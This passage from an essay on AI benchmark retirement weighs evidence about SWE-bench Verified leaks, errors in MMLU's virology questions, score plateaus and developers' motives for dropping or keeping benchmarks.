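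The conversion rate is uncertain too. METR's estimate that the merge rate rises more slowly than the test score held for two of the three projects, but the scikit-learn results suggested the opposite. The leaks settle the decision, because once models can recite the fixes, a higher score may reflect memory, and repairing the tests won't change that. A large drop would still be worth investigating, so it makes sense to keep running the benchmark.

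Biology benchmarks need to be judged individually. San Joaquin and colleagues cite an analysis that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. Nobody should use MMLU's virology section for a safety decision until its errors are corrected. Results from the harder Virology Capabilities Test can still be a reason to take precautions sooner, but not an estimate of how much a novice would gain from using a model.

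### The case for leaving a flawed benchmark alone

A good argument for being slow to retire a benchmark is that research needs a shared measure, as even critics of bracket scoring such as Gaizauskas and colleagues accepted. A shared score lets a student see whether an idea beats a company's work, even if the score is a poor guide to the target. Correcting FrontierMath's many errors, for example, left the order of the models broadly the same. METR, whose study did a good deal to lower confidence in SWE-bench Verified, says explicitly that people can still use benchmarks to compare models.

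An evaluator can also mistake a temporary plateau for a permanent one. In Ott and colleagues' data, 22% of the curves were flat for a long time before they jumped. Anyone who dropped those benchmarks during the flat years would have missed the jump and had no earlier scores to compare it with.

The decision may also be self-interested. San Joaquin and colleagues worry about developers who keep benchmarks that flatter them, but a developer can also gain by dropping one that a competitor leads. When OpenAI called for SWE-bench Verified to be retired, Anthropic's models had held the top score for most of the benchmark's history. OpenAI's evidence was good and included leaks of the benchmark into its own models, so the motive doesn't refute the conclusion. But it is a reason to let an outside body decide, where one is willing.

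These arguments support keeping a flawed benchmark for ranking systems, but they give little support to the wider claims. A shared benchmark for parsers was useful in 2010 whether or not it measured understanding. Keeping one also has a drawback, because researchers choose methods by the score, and a field can spend years improving something its users no longer need.

The replacement of SWE-bench Verified shows the risk of retiring a benchmark hastily. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in its place, then withdrew that recommendation after five months. It now hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks from scratch, which will take time. If it had kept publishing both scores during those five months, with a warning on the older one, readers would at least have had one unbroken series of scores and a set of models tested on both benchmarks.
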